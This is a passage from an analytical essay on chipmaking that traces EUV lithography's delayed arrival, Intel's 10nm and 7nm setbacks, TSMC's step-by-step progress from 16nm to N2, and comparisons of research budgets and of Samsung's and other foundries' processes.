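Resist needs a certain dose of light to form a pattern, so a machine with a weaker light source takes longer to expose each wafer. IEEE Spectrum reported that ASML planned to start shipping a production machine in 2012 with a 250-watt source, enough for 125 wafers an hour. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV Remains Elusive*, the sources in its trial machines produced 10 watts, enough for six or seven wafers an hour, up from 1 or 2 watts a year earlier.

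Much of the improvement came from reshaping the tin droplets that produce the light. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, so that the main pulse hits more of the tin. Engineers had early results in 2011, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening*, they needed several more years to understand the physics well enough to exploit it. According to *EUV Source for High Volume Manufacturing*, a presentation by an ASML engineer (Fomenkov, 2017), laser power doubled to 40 kilowatts, and the share of its energy that became EUV light tripled to 6%. The share of power that operators held in reserve to keep the dose steady fell from 50% to 10%. Multiplied together, these three changes increased usable EUV power about elevenfold.

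Progress was slow until about 2015, as figures from those presentations and from Semiconductor Digest's *EUV: Coming but Not Here Yet* and Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, show:

| Date | Light source | Throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 55 W | | IEEE Spectrum |
| 2014 | 40 to 60 W | 100 wafers a day | Semiconductor Digest |
| Early 2016 | 200 W in ASML's tests | | IEEE Spectrum |
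| Late 2017 | 250 W in ASML's tests | 126 wafers an hour, at 207 W | Fomenkov |
| 2019 | 250 W at chipmakers | 170 wafers an hour on the newest model | Fomenkov |

The hourly figures come from ASML's own tests and exclude repair time. In early 2016, EUV machines at chipmakers were running 70 to 80% of the time, while the target for DUV machines was 95%.

Throughput decided whether a factory could afford EUV. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a week and uses EUV on five layers would need 50,000 exposures a week. That would take about 71 machines at the 2014 rate of 100 wafers a day per machine, but only five at the later rate of 1,500. In 2017 ASML had orders for 27 machines worth €2.8 billion, according to New Electronics, or about €100 million each. At that price, the machines would have cost around €7 billion at the earlier rate and €500 million at the later one.

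Samsung began production with EUV in late 2018 and TSMC in 2019. Intel was the last of the three to use EUV for its products, according to AnandTech's *Intel 4 Process Node In Detail*. By mid-2019 chipmakers had installed 38 EUV machines of the main production model, compared with 15 of all production models in late 2017. They had exposed more wafers with EUV since January 2018 than in the previous seven years combined. ASML's presentations give only worldwide totals, so they don't show how far Intel's stock of machines lagged behind TSMC's.

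ASML reached its 250-watt goal about five years late, a longer delay than Intel's at 10nm, even though it had funding from its three largest customers and a strong commercial reason to hurry. This is good evidence that the work was hard, and Intel's managers could not have made it easy.

### Kelleher's account of 10nm

Ann Kelleher, who took charge of Intel's process development in 2020, has made the fullest case that the lack of EUV explains the 10nm failure. In *AnandTech Interview with Dr. Ann Kelleher* (Cutress, 2022), she said that Intel had aimed for very aggressive scaling and that EUV "wasn't ready at the time when the 10 nm node was being defined". She thought 10nm would have avoided its problems if it had used EUV. By the time EUV was ready, Intel could no longer add it because of how it had designed the process.

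She is probably right that EUV would have helped. Intel's tightest wires at 10nm were 36 nm apart, and a single EUV exposure can print wires about 33 nm apart. EUV would have helped even more with cutting the lines. James examined later versions of 10nm and found that Intel used three masks to cut the fins and four to cut the lowest layer of wires. Adding the exposure that forms the lines gives four exposures for the fins and five for the wires, which fits Krzanich's remark about "four, five, six layers of patterning". One EUV mask could have replaced several of the cutting masks, leaving fewer chances for a cut to land in the wrong place.

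EUV would have helped much less with the cobalt wires or the contacts above the gate, which depend more on filling and etching than on printing. Kelleher declined to go through the modules one by one, but she said Intel had abandoned "one or two" of the features that had been a real challenge and learned to make the others work. Intel's next process, Intel 4, hints at which it abandoned. According to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology*, Intel kept the contacts above the gate and the single dummy gate, but replaced the cobalt in the lowest wires with an improved form of copper.

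Cobalt therefore looks like a more likely cause of the defects than it did in 2018. The change to the new copper doesn't prove that cobalt caused them, though, because Intel had another reason for it. James explains that the new copper kept signal delays in the wires about the same even as the wires shrank.

TSMC's N7 process reached a similar density in 2018 without EUV, which is a bigger problem for Kelleher's argument. Lacking EUV hurt Intel because of the dimensions Intel had chosen.

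### Was it reasonable to design 10nm without EUV?

Kelleher did not say when Intel defined 10nm. Intel had a density target for 7nm by April 2018, about three years before it planned to make the chips. It hoped to ship 10nm in 2015 or 2016, so on a similar schedule, it would have settled the main dimensions in 2012 or 2013.

EUV was a poor choice in those years because the light source had reached less than a quarter of the power it needed, and ASML had repeatedly missed its own forecasts. Intel's tightest wires would also have been at the limit of the machine's resolution, since ASML rated its 2013 EUV machine for a pitch of 44 nm, or 36 nm with special illumination.

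Informed people still doubted EUV in 2016, when Chris Mack, a lithography expert who had once bet his sports car against the technology, told IEEE Spectrum that it might not be ready in time for anyone to use. TSMC, which had also helped to fund ASML's research, planned only to "exercise" EUV at 7nm and to rely on it at 5nm, around 2020. Intel's decision to leave EUV out of 10nm was reasonable and turned out to be right, because a 10nm process that depended on EUV would have had to wait until 2018 or 2019, about when Intel's DUV version arrived anyway.

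The density target is harder to defend on these grounds. Intel knew it would have to print 10nm with DUV light when it chose a metal pitch just beyond the reach of double patterning. Kelleher treats the ambitious target and the lack of EUV as an unlucky combination, but Intel set the target and could have relaxed it to suit the tools it had.

### Could Intel have added EUV later?

When Intel invested in ASML, it said it was prepared to keep extending DUV if EUV was late, according to CDRinfo's *Intel Invests In ASML*. It seems to have given less thought to its own process running so late that EUV would be ready first.

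Replacing DUV with EUV on a finished process is slow because both the chip design and the manufacturing steps depend on how each layer is printed. Intel had designed its cells and wiring rules around the long parallel lines of quadruple patterning. EUV is suited to different shapes and produces different errors. Even if every shape stayed the same, the factory would need new masks, a new resist and new etching recipes, and engineers would have to qualify them all. If the shapes changed, Intel would also have to redo its processor layouts.

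Switching to EUV probably never looked faster than fixing the existing process. In July 2015, when Intel announced the first year of delay, EUV machines were still processing only a few hundred wafers a day. By April 2018 they were fast enough, but Intel believed it had found fixes for the existing process and would reach volume production in 2019. A redesign for EUV would probably have taken longer.

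To keep the option of using EUV open, Intel would have had to restrict some layers from the beginning to shapes and spacings that both kinds of machine could print, which would have meant giving up some density. If 10nm had shipped in 2016, Intel would have given up that density without ever using the option. But the 14nm process had already been late, and Intel was planning a harder one, so it should have allowed for a long delay. Failing to do so was a separate mistake from the density target, and probably a smaller one. Kelleher evidently also considers it a mistake, since she said that Intel now designs its processes so that it can add a new lithography machine as soon as one is ready.

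### Did Intel invest too late?

Others have judged Intel more harshly. In April 2024, Pat Gelsinger, who had become chief executive in 2021, blamed a $7 billion operating loss at Intel's manufacturing business on several bad decisions, including one made years earlier against using EUV, TechCentral reported. PC Gamer's *Intel's chip foundry keeps losing billions of dollars* reports that he also said Intel took far too long to switch to EUV. Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, said in 2025 that Intel had decided "probably a decade ago" not to invest in EUV at the rate TSMC did (Fudzilla, *No quick way back for Intel*, 2025).

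If Haas meant money for developing the technology, he was wrong, because Intel put almost three times as much into ASML as TSMC did. He may have meant buying machines and learning to use them. That is plausible, but he gave no figures, and both companies were testing EUV machines in their factories by early 2016. Gelsinger had access to the records, but he was also attributing a large loss to decisions made before he took over.

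The criticism also fits 7nm better than 10nm. A decade before Haas spoke, Intel had already fixed the design of 10nm and was late in delivering it, but it could still have used more EUV on the next process, 7nm.

### The plan for 7nm

Intel designed 7nm to avoid what it thought had gone wrong at 10nm, by using EUV and attempting a smaller increase in density. In April 2018 the target was 2.4 times the density of 10nm, according to Tom's Hardware, down from the 2.7-fold increase Intel had attempted at 10nm. In July 2019 Swan gave a figure of 2.0, which he described as "back to the historical Moore's Law curve", according to PC Gamer's *Intel says it was too aggressive pursuing 10nm*. Intel's 10nm density was 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, so a 2.4-fold increase would give 242 million and a 2.0-fold increase 202 million. Swan did not explain the difference. Intel may have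 lowered its target, or he may have been rounding to the traditional doubling.

He also said that at 10nm Intel had put performance first "at a time when predictability was really important". Intel told investors in May 2019 that it would start 7nm production in 2021. The first product was to be a graphics processor for data centres, followed by processors for personal computers and servers. According to *Intel Process Technology Update* (Shilov, 2019), a separate team had developed 7nm independently of 10nm, so there was some reason to hope that the problems at 10nm would not spread to 7nm.

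### The delay of July 2020

On 23 July 2020, Intel (2020) announced that the yield of its 7nm process was about twelve months behind its internal target and that 7nm processors would arrive about six months later than planned. Swan told analysts to expect the first 7nm processor, a PC chip, in late 2022 or early 2023, and server processors in the first half of 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2020).

He said Intel had found a "defect mode" that lowered the yield, had traced its cause, and saw "no fundamental roadblocks" (quoted in Bicheno, 2020, *Intel shares dive on continued manufacturing woes*). He did not say which layer or step was at fault. Krzanich had given similar assurances about 14nm in 2013 and about 10nm in 2018.

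This time investors were less patient, and the shares fell 10% in after-hours trading. Swan also said that Intel might make its chips in "our fabs or somebody else's". Pressman (2020), in *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement*, called this unprecedented.

A twelve-month yield problem could delay products by only six months partly because Intel was changing how it built processors. Swan said Intel would reduce the effect of the delay by dividing a processor into several smaller chips, called tiles, and joining them in one package. Only the tile with the processor cores had to use the new process. *Is Intel Back?* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) gives that tile's area in the first product as about 70 square millimetres. At one defect per square centimetre, the yield formula predicts that half of such tiles would work, compared with 14% of single chips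 of 200 square millimetres. Intel could therefore start selling at a defect density almost three times as high as the larger chip would allow. Its original schedule may also have had some slack.

### The redesign and Intel 4

In March 2021, a few weeks after replacing Swan, Gelsinger gave a different explanation. He said EUV was still immature when Intel first designed 7nm, so engineers limited its use, which made the process more complex. The 10nm delay then held up 7nm while EUV became reliable, and this "ultimately put us on the wrong side of the EUV maturity curve". Intel had since redesigned the process to use more than twice as much EUV (IT World Canada, *Intel announces standalone foundry services group, updates technology roadmap, and more*).

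Swan had described a single defect, while Gelsinger described an entire design that was outdated. Both accounts could be true, since a process with more patterning steps has more places for such a defect to appear. But neither said that the limited use of EUV had caused the 2020 defect, and Intel has not published enough to show whether it did.

In July 2021 Intel renamed its 7nm process Intel 4 and said it would use EUV on up to twelve layers, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel 2021 Process Technology Update* (2021). If Gelsinger was counting layers, the original design had used EUV on fewer than six. Kelleher said defect density now matched Intel's expectations, and Intel promised products in the first half of 2023.

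Even after the redesign, Intel 4 was far from a pure EUV process. Its tightest wires are 30 nm apart. One EUV exposure would need a k1 of

15 × 0.33 / 13.5 = 0.37

which is more demanding than the 0.4 that makes EUV comfortable. Intel kept quadruple patterning for these wires. James thinks it probably used EUV for the cuts, the contacts and the connections between layers. Intel reported 20% fewer masks than for Intel 7 but only 5% fewer process steps. EUV made the process simpler, though less dramatically than the history of waiting for it might suggest.

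Intel also limited what the Intel 4 process had to support. Real World Tech's *Intel 4 Process Scales Logic with Design, Materials, and EUV* explains that engineers left out the high-density cells that graphics chips and many other designs need, because Intel 4 was mainly for processor cores. This let them concentrate on EUV and the new wiring. Intel planned to offer a fuller set of features in the next version, Intel 3.

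It is hard to say whether Intel met its density target, because the 10nm figure of 100.8 million transistors per square millimeter refers to high-density cells, which Intel 4 does not have. *Intel 4 CMOS Technology Featuring Advanced FinFET Transistors*, Intel's own paper, claims a doubling of density for high-performance cells. Patel (2022), in *Meteor Lake Die Shot and Architecture Analysis*, measured circuits in a photograph of the first Intel 4 chip and found that they took up about 40% less area than on Intel 7, which makes them about 1.7 times as dense. This is compatible with Intel's claim, because a real processor contains memory and other circuits that may shrink less than logic cells do.

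Intel declared its Intel 4 process ready for manufacturing in December 2022. The first product, a laptop processor called Meteor Lake, went on sale in late 2023, roughly a year after the date Swan had given in July 2020. Patel and colleagues estimated in April 2024 that Intel had needed fewer than 20,000 Intel 4 wafers for a year of Meteor Lake production. By comparison, Apple's chips alone were using more than 45,000 wafers a month on TSMC's 5nm and 3nm processes.

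### Why did 7nm slip too?

The 7nm delay makes it hard to blame the 10nm delay on the lack of EUV alone. At 7nm Intel had EUV machines, a lower density target and a different development team, but its yield still fell a year behind plan. Something else must have contributed, either the remaining difficulty of the work or the way Intel managed it.

If Gelsinger is right that Intel designed 7nm while EUV was immature and then had to hold it back because of 10nm, the second delay was partly a result of the first and shouldn't count as a separate failure. It isn't clear how problems with 10nm would have held back 7nm if the two processes had independent teams. The teams may still have competed for factories, equipment and experienced engineers. Krzanich had expected about 80% of the 10nm equipment to be usable for either the next node or the previous one.

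But a delay also gives engineers time to revise a process. ASML had machines running at 125 wafers an hour in 2017, and Samsung and TSMC were making chips with EUV by 2019. Intel announced its redesign in March 2021, eight months after it revealed the yield problem. Engineers may have started work on it earlier, but Swan did not mention a redesign in July 2020. Intel seems to have repeated its 10nm mistake of designing a process around the state of EUV at one date and keeping that design as the machines improved. It had less excuse the second time, because its competitors were already using the machines.

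Some delay was likely in any case. A company using EUV for the first time has to learn to keep its masks clean, adjust the resist and deal with small holes that randomly fail to form. Intel was doing this while also changing the metal in its wires and shrinking the main dimensions of the transistor. It got the process into production after narrowing the range of circuits it supported and limiting its use to one small tile. Intel also had better EUV machines by then, so the smaller scope may be only part of the reason it succeeded.

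## TSMC's path from 16nm to 2nm

Intel introduced many new techniques at once in its 10nm process, and again in its 7nm process. TSMC adopted several of the same techniques but spread them over a decade. The table lists TSMC's main nodes since 2015, with density in millions of transistors per square millimetre. Most densities are analysts' estimates based on standard-cell dimensions.

| Process | Volume production | Density | Tightest metal pitch | EUV layers | Main change |
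|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm | 2015 | 29 | 64 nm | 0 | FinFET transistors |
| 10nm | Around the start of 2017 | 53 | 42 to 44 nm | 0 | Smaller pitches |
| N7 | April 2018 | 91 to 97 | 40 nm | 0 | Shorter cells |
| N7+ | 2019 | 114 | 40 nm | 4 | First use of EUV |
| N5 | 2020 | 138 | 28 nm | Up to 14 | EUV on many layers |
| N3 | December 2022 | 197 | 23 nm (second version) | About 25 | Last FinFET node |
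| N2 | Late 2025 | 313 | 26 nm | Not disclosed | Nanosheet transistors |

### From 40nm to 16nm

TSMC had a yield failure of its own in 2009, at its 40nm node. Nvidia and AMD, which design large graphics processors, could not get enough working chips. TSMC raised the yield to about 60% by the summer, but it fell back to about 40% in the autumn. The company blamed poorly matched process chambers: machines of the same type were treating wafers slightly differently. In early 2010 it said it had solved the problem. The trouble lasted months, not years, probably because engineers could adjust the machines without changing the dimensions of the process.

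TSMC's next difficult transition was to wires less than 71 nm apart, which are too close to print with a single DUV exposure. Its 20nm node, in 2014, used double patterning to print wires 64 nm apart and kept the older flat transistor. A year later, its 16nm process introduced the FinFET but reused the 20nm wiring. If a 16nm chip failed, engineers could look first at the transistors, because the wiring had been in production for a year.

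TSMC's 16nm process was hardly denser than its 20nm process. At 29 million transistors per square millimetre, it also trailed Intel's 14nm process, which had reached 37.5 million a year earlier. Intel had been making FinFETs since 2011, so TSMC was adopting a type of transistor that Intel had already proved in volume production.

### N7

TSMC's 10nm process raised density about 1.8-fold by shrinking the main dimensions, and its 7nm process, N7, raised it by a similar factor. The two steps more than tripled density in under three years. Intel attempted a 2.7-fold increase in a single step, which took five years.

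In April 2016 TSMC said it would begin trial production of N7 in the first half of 2017. In April 2017 it started risk production, in which a factory makes chips before fully qualifying the process. It used memory chips, which are convenient for testing a process because engineers can locate each failing cell by its address. TSMC announced volume production in April 2018, the same month Krzanich postponed Intel's 10nm process to 2019.

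N7 used the same kind of DUV machine as Intel's 10nm process, so better lithography cannot explain why it was ready first. TSMC used quadruple patterning for the fins, which are 30 nm apart, but kept the wires 40 nm apart, where double patterning still works. It also spaced the features widely enough to cut a layer of wires with one mask, compared with four for the lowest layer in later versions of Intel's 10nm.

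TSMC reached a high density with wires spaced further apart than Intel's by running fewer of them across each cell. Its densest N7 cells were 240 nm tall, enough for six wires at a 40 nm pitch. Intel's were 272 nm tall, enough for about seven and a half wires at 36 nm. TSMC's gates were slightly further apart, at 57 nm compared with 54 nm. Cell height times gate pitch was 13,680 square nanometres for TSMC and 14,688 for Intel, so TSMC's cell was 7% smaller by this measure. Intel's process was still denser overall, probably because neighbouring cells shared a dummy gate. A short cell leaves less room for fins and connections, which matters less in a phone than in a fast desktop processor.

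Overall, N7 was 4 to 10% less dense than Intel's 10nm. By accepting slightly lower density, TSMC avoided quadruple patterning for its wires. This suggests that Krzanich was right when he said of Intel's density target that 10% could make a great deal of difference.

The comparison with Intel overstates TSMC's advantage in one respect, because TSMC's first N7 customers needed only small chips. In autumn 2018, Apple and Huawei released phones with N7 processors smaller than one square centimetre. AMD's N7 server processors followed in August 2019 with up to 64 cores, but AMD had divided each processor into several chips. The small chips containing the cores used N7, while the large chip connecting them used GlobalFoundries' older 14nm process. Intel was trying to make each large server processor as a single chip, which requires a much lower defect density. The fairest comparison is probably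 with Intel's Ice Lake laptop processor, which shipped about a year after N7 entered volume production.

### EUV on four layers, then fourteen

TSMC first used EUV in N7+, a variant of N7 with four EUV-printed layers. N7+ kept the 40 nm wire pitch but was about a fifth denser than N7. TSMC announced in October 2019 that it was delivering N7+ chips in high volume.

Few customers depended on N7+, the new process that used EUV. TSMC also offered N7P, an improved version of N7 that used only DUV. Customers could reuse existing N7 designs on N7P but not on N7+. Apple chose N7P for its 2019 phone processor. Huawei used N7+ for the 5G version of its Kirin 990 and ordinary N7 for the 4G version. If EUV had failed, most of TSMC's customers would still have received their chips. Intel's only alternative to 10nm was to keep selling 14nm processors.

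N5 then used EUV on up to 14 layers and reduced the tightest wire pitch from 40 nm to 28 nm. This was a much larger change than N7+, and TSMC designed N5 without results from a full year of EUV production. It started risk production of N5 in April 2019, six months before it announced high-volume deliveries of N7+. Experience with N7+ could therefore help engineers find and fix defects in N5, but it came too late to guide the choice of dimensions.

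In December 2019 TSMC reported an average yield of about 80% on N5 test chips. These measured only 17.92 square millimetres, and the yield formula gives

defect density = −ln(0.80) / 0.1792 = 1.25 defects per square centimetre

At that defect density, only 29% of one-square-centimetre chips would work. Like Intel, TSMC had a process that could make small chips well but larger ones badly. But TSMC still had several months before volume production, and its defect rate fell quickly enough for Apple and Huawei to launch phones with N5 chips in October 2020.

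### The first version of N3

TSMC planned to start volume production of N3 in the second half of 2022 and announced on 29 December that production had begun. It first earned revenue from N3 chips in 2023. Apple was the only major customer for the first version. Most others waited for the revised version, N3E, which entered production in late 2023.

N3E was less dense than the first version of N3. TSMC widened the gate pitch from 45 to 48 nm and lowered its claimed increase in logic density over N5 from 70% to 60%. Memory cells grew from 0.0199 to 0.021 square micrometres, the same area as in N5. Analysts estimated that TSMC also reduced the number of EUV layers from about 25 to 19. Customers that moved from the first version to N3E had to redo their layouts.

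The wires show why N3 was hard. N3E's tightest metal pitch is 23 nm, and printing it in one EUV exposure would need a k1 of

11.5 × 0.33 / 13.5 = 0.28

DUV factories ran at this value after many years of practice and without EUV's shortage of photons. At this pitch, a factory generally needs some form of multi-patterning even with EUV, so the difficulty that EUV had removed returned only four years later.

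N3 is the closest TSMC has come to repeating Intel's mistake at 10nm. The first version was expensive and attracted few customers, and TSMC addressed this partly by lowering its density target. It had announced the relaxed version by June 2022, before the original entered volume production. Intel was still aiming for its original 2.7-fold density increase in July 2018, three years after announcing the first delay. TSMC may have adjusted sooner because its customers could compare the two versions and refuse the first, while Intel's factories had to satisfy only Intel's own designers.

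By N3, TSMC had also adopted the contacts above the gate and the single dummy gate that Intel had introduced at 10nm. James thought this left little room to improve the FinFET, because fin height, gate length and the number of fins per transistor had all reached their limits.

### N2 and the next change

N2 replaced the FinFET with a transistor made of nanosheets, thin horizontal layers of silicon that the gate surrounds on all sides. This gives the gate better control over the current. The nanosheet transistor was TSMC's first new type since 16nm, and the company again avoided shrinking everything else at the same time. According to published estimates, N2's gate pitch is 48 nm, the same as N3E's, and its tightest metal pitch is 26 nm, slightly wider than N3E's. TSMC says volume production began in 2025 as planned.

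The next process, A16, moves the wires that supply power to the back of the wafer, leaving more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC had planned to make this change in N2P, an improved version of N2, but postponed it to A16. It is basing A16 on N2's design rules and keeping the same dimensions. TSMC brought N2 into production without the newest EUV machines, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. In 2025 it was still developing the lithography for them.

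TSMC has usually changed either the transistor or the way it prints the wires, but not both at once. N5 and the first N3 were its most ambitious steps, and N3 also gave it the most trouble. TSMC's business may be part of the reason for this pattern, along with engineering caution. Its customers spend years preparing designs for a process, and phone makers need chips on a fixed date every year, so a late node is worse for a foundry than a slightly less dense one.

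### Two research budgets

TSMC took the lead with a much smaller research budget, although the gap has narrowed:

| Year | Intel | TSMC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $6.6 billion | $0.9 billion | 7.0 |
| 2014 | $11.5 billion | $1.9 billion | 6.1 |
| 2017 | $13.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 4.9 |
| 2021 | $15.2 billion | $4.5 billion | 3.4 |
| 2024 | $16.5 billion | $6.4 billion | 2.6 |
| 2025 | $13.8 billion | $7.9 billion | 1.7 |

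The R&D spending figures come from the companies' annual accounts. For 2021, edgar.tools compiles Intel's total from its filings, and Macrotrends' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Research and Development Expenses 2010-2024* gives TSMC's in dollars. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the US research centre ICLE, also includes the 2024 figures. For 2025, TSMC reports NT$246.4 billion, or about $7.9 billion at NT$31 to the dollar.

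The ratio fell mainly because TSMC's budget grew, though Intel's budget also shrank by 17% in 2025. Intel's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* attributes that decrease mostly to job cuts.

These totals are a poor guide to what each company spent on manufacturing technology. Intel's include processor design, and even its 2025 filing, which reports its factories' results separately, gives only one figure for research. The best clue is in Intel's 2014 annual report, which says that about 70% of its research spending went to technology and intellectual property shared across its businesses. That would be about $8 billion, which presumably includes manufacturing but may also include processor cores and other designs used in several product lines. Intel's spending on manufacturing research was therefore probably no more than about four times TSMC's whole research budget that year, and the two could have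 been much closer.

TSMC's budget also covers work outside the leading edge. In 2025 the company was developing processes for car electronics, radio chips, display drivers and image sensors, along with new ways of stacking chips in one package. Excluding this work from TSMC's total would widen the gap with Intel, but excluding chip design from Intel's total would narrow it.

TSMC's customers pay for much of the work that turns a process into products. Apple, Nvidia and AMD employ their own designers and record the spending in their own accounts. They also test TSMC's processes by trying out circuits on them. TSMC reports that customers completed and qualified circuit designs for N2 during 2025, while its engineers were still improving the yield. Intel's product groups do similar work for its factories, but at Intel's expense.

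Equipment suppliers pay for another large part of the progress. ASML's research made N7+ and N5 possible, and TSMC directly funded only a little of it. This does not explain why TSMC did better than Intel, since Intel could buy the same machines.

Wages also distort the comparison, because engineers in Taiwan earn less than engineers in Oregon, where Intel develops its processes. A dollar therefore bought TSMC more hours of research, and the ratio of Intel's research inputs to TSMC's was smaller than the ratio of their budgets.

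A foundry can also spread its research costs over more sales. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025 and spent 6.5% of its revenue on research, compared with 26% at Intel. ICLE argues that this is one of the main advantages of the foundry model, along with keeping expensive machines busy. This advantage helps explain how TSMC could afford to keep raising its research budget, but not how it did so well with a small budget in 2017.

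### Slower and more expensive since 2018

TSMC's nodes have been arriving further apart. About a year and a half separated 16nm from 10nm, and N7 followed about 15 months later. N5 took another two years, N3 more than two and a half, and N2 three.

Density growth has slowed even more than the schedule. Density doubled about every 20 months from 16nm to N7. From N7 in 2018 to N2 in 2025, it rose about 3.4-fold, according to the estimates in the first table, or a doubling every 4.3 years.

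Those estimates are unreliable for single steps. They give N5 about 1.5 times the density of N7, while TSMC claimed 1.84 times. They give N2 1.45 times the density of N3E, while TSMC promised only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The analysts probably used different methods or different cells at each node. But the discrepancies largely cancel from N7 to N2. TSMC's own claims for N5, N3E and N2 multiply to a 3.4- to 3.5-fold increase, almost the same as the estimates.

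Meanwhile, research spending rose from NT$85.9 billion in 2018 to NT$246.4 billion in 2025. Using the annual figures in Stock Alarm's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited* for the years up to 2024, and TSMC's accounts for 2025, gives a rough cost for each doubling of density:

| | 2016 to 2018 | 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total research spending | NT$238 billion | NT$1,122 billion |
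| Doublings of density | 1.66 (16nm to N7) | 1.78 (N7 to N2) |
| Spending per doubling | NT$143 billion | NT$630 billion |

Each doubling cost more than four times as much in the second period as in the first. Some of the increase reflects higher wages and more work on packaging. The periods also do not match the nodes exactly, because research on a node starts years before production. Corrections for these factors would have to be very large to remove the trend.

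Capital spending has risen about as steeply, from roughly $10.5 billion in 2018 to $41 billion in 2025, the latter figure from TickerLeague. This is weaker evidence of difficulty, because TSMC has also been building factories to meet demand for AI chips. Capital spending was 33% of revenue in 2025, near the bottom of the 30 to 50% range that ICLE reports as typical for TSMC since 2009. Equipment prices are more direct evidence of difficulty. The newest EUV machines cost over $400 million each, more than twice as much as the earlier model.

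TSMC's growing research budget hasn't strained its finances either. Its operating expenses, which include research, were 7.8% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). They were 9% in 2025.

The years after 2018 are a better measure of how hard chips have become to improve, because until then TSMC was mostly catching up. It adopted the FinFET four years after Intel and could buy machines that suppliers had already debugged with other customers. Research that follows a proven path is cheaper, so the low cost of TSMC's early doublings is a poor guide to the cost of advancing the leading edge. The change was gradual, since in 2017 TSMC's 10nm process was already denser than anything Intel had in volume production. But from N7 onwards, TSMC usually had to solve problems without a competitor's example to follow.

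The slowdown since then is also hard to blame on bad management. TSMC has mostly met its dates, and it had more money and more customers each year. With Intel stalled, it may have felt less pressure to hurry, and its customers increasingly wanted lower power consumption as well as density. But the slow shrinkage of its memory cells suggests that technical limits were at least partly responsible. The cell's area fell from 0.027 square micrometres in N7 to 0.021 in N5. TSMC then announced a 20% increase in memory density for N3, but achieved only about 5% in the first version and none in N3E. N2 finally reduced the cell to 0.0175 square micrometres in 2025, only 17% smaller than five years earlier.

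## Samsung, GlobalFoundries and SMIC at the same level of difficulty

TSMC's success at 7nm may show only that TSMC was unusually good, so it helps to compare three other foundries that aimed for roughly the same chip density as Intel's 10nm process, with different tools, budgets and customers. Samsung adopted EUV first, GlobalFoundries gave up, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, reached that density years later without EUV. The table gives densities in millions of transistors per square millimetre.

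| Process | Production | Density | Gate pitch | Tightest metal pitch | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | 91 to 97 | 57 nm | 40 nm | No |
| Samsung 7nm | Late 2018 | 95 to 101 | 54 nm | 36 nm | Yes |
| Intel 10nm | 2019 | 101 | 54 nm | 36 nm | No |
| GlobalFoundries 7nm | Cancelled in 2018 | | 56 nm | 40 nm | No |
| SMIC N+1 | By 2022 | 89 | 66 nm | 44 nm | No |
| SMIC N+3 | 2025 | 113 | 57 nm | 32.5 nm | No |

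### Samsung's 7nm process

Samsung's 7nm process had the same gate pitch and the same tightest metal pitch as Intel's 10nm process, and about the same density. It is therefore a fair guide to what Intel's process might have looked like with EUV. Samsung printed its 36 nm wires in one EUV exposure, which requires a k1 of

18 × 0.33 / 13.5 = 0.44

and leaves plenty of margin. Intel needed quadruple patterning and several cutting masks for wires at the same pitch. EUV did not free Samsung from multi-patterning altogether, because it used EUV on only about a fifth of the layers and still built others from several DUV steps.

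Samsung started production in late 2018, but its first phone processor with EUV-printed layers, the Exynos 9825, appeared only in August 2019. Apple and Huawei had announced phone processors made on TSMC's N7 almost a year earlier. Samsung had made Qualcomm's previous flagship phone processor, but Qualcomm also moved to N7 in the meantime. Intel's Ice Lake started shipping at about the same time as the Exynos 9825, so EUV did not bring this combination of pitches to market sooner than Intel's troubled DUV process did.

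### Gate-all-around transistors

Samsung was also first to replace the FinFET with a gate-all-around transistor. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls the current through a strip of silicon called the channel. When the gate is very short, the voltage at the far end of the channel also affects the current, and some current leaks through while the switch is off. Covering more of the channel with the gate reduces this leakage. The gate covers only the top of the channel in the older flat transistor, three sides in a FinFET, and all four sides in a gate-all-around transistor.

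Samsung builds the transistor's channel as a stack of nanosheets. Engineers grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cut the stack into narrow strips, and etch away the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets held at both ends. They then fill the gaps, which are only about ten nanometres high, with a thin insulator and the gate metal. Much of this work happens underneath the sheets, where inspection machines have trouble seeing defects. In return, designers can make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power, whereas with a FinFET they can only add or remove whole fins.

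In 2019 Samsung planned to start making 3nm chips with nanosheet transistors in 2021. It started in June 2022, about three and a half years before TSMC began volume production of N2, its own nanosheet process. The first customer was a Chinese company that made chips for mining cryptocurrency. These chips suit an immature process because they are small and repeat one simple circuit many times.

The new transistor did not give Samsung a density lead. Samsung claimed that its 3nm process took up 16% less area than its 5nm process and used 45% less power. Estimates put the 3nm process at about 150 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 197 million for TSMC's N3, which still used FinFETs and entered volume production six months later. Samsung's gate pitch was 54 nm, the same as at 7nm. In 2024, a second version of the process reduced the pitch to 48 nm and raised the density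 to about 190 million.

Samsung kept the old gate pitch when it changed the transistor, a cautious approach much like TSMC's at 16nm and N2. Samsung still struggled to attract customers, so limiting the number of changes isn't enough to ensure a smooth transition, though it may be necessary.

### Samsung's position in 2026

Samsung does not publish its yields, so the evidence comes from its customers, its finances and the trade press. According to *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (Farooqui, 2026), its foundry business has lost billions of dollars every year since 2022 because it could not win enough orders to pay for its factories. Low yield is a likely reason for the shortage of orders, but Samsung also sells its own phones and processors, and some potential customers may prefer not to give their designs to a competitor.

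Orders improved in 2026. In July, Samsung told investors that it expected to win more than twice as many 2nm projects as in 2025 and was in talks with the chip designer Broadcom (Chen, 2026, *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks*). In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* that Samsung's foundry factories could be almost full by the end of the year after a long period of underuse.

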